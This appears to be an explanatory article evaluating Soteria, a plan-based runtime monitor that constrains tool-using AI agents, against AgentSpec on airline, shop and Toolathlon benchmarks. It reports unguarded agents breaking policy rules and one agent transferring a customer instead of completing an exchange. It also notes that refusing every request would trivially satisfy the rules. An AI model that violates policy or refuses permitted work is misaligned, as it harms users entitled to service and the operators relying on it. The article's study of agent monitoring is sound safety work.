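The main results also come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, but allowed Soteria only three planning retries instead of eight to save money. On average, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the margins of error overlap. It's unclear how much of the drop from 60% came from fewer retries and how much from a lucky first run. Soteria had no violations in the five runs, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

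### Which parts of Soteria helped

He and colleagues also tested Soteria's parts on the airline tasks, starting from an agent that writes a plan and follows it without any checks. Each row of the table adds one part to the row above:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: clean | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: clean | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plan verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
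| Sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Run-time monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

The monitor made the largest difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent completed 62% of the tasks both before and after He et al. added the monitor, but more than a third of the earlier successes included a violation. Blocking a call apparently didn't stop the agent from finishing, probably because the monitor's message and the plan both indicate the next step.

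No version had the monitor without a plan, so the test can't separate the monitor's effect from the plan's. AgentSpec is the closest comparison, since it applies rules without a plan, and it reached only 36% with Gemini 3 Flash. But it also missed violations, so the comparison isn't exact.

Some of Soteria's gains come mainly from guiding the agent rather than blocking its actions. Without a safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 made the required change in only 57% of the shop tasks that called for one. In one task, it looked up the customer, the order and the products over 11 calls, then transferred the customer to a human clerk without making the exchange. With Soteria, it always made the change, because the plan told it which tool to call and when.

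### What 100% conformance establishes

The 100% means that no run broke any of the 98 formulas that He and colleagues wrote for the three sets of tasks. For most rules, this follows from the design, because runs are checked for conformance against the same formulas that the monitor has already enforced. The figure is therefore good evidence that the monitor works as intended, and should hold for other models too. It's more impressive for rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, because a monitor can't enforce these by blocking alone.

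Conformance doesn't show that the formulas are right. He et al. corrected some of them during their audit, and the published versions still seem to allow a passenger to upgrade and then cancel. Conformance also doesn't show that the agent is useful, since an agent that refuses every request would score 100% on the airline's rules.

With Claude Opus 4.6 on Toolathlon, the agent completed 13 of 43 tasks (30.2%) without a safeguard, five of them (11.6%) without a violation. With Soteria, it completed eight (18.6%), all without a violation. The airline would probably accept the lower completion rate if each violation were a wrong refund. But most violations on Toolathlon came from writing a file without first looking at the folder or reading the result back afterwards. Some of the eight tasks that the unguarded agent completed with violations may have turned out exactly as the user wanted.

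A conformance figure therefore needs a second figure beside it, showing how much acceptable work the checks let through. An agent can avoid all harmful actions by declining everything, so *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which tests whether agents should act on stored information, also reports the share of safe actions that the gate allows at the first attempt. The airline could likewise count how many of the passengers entitled to cancel manage to do so.
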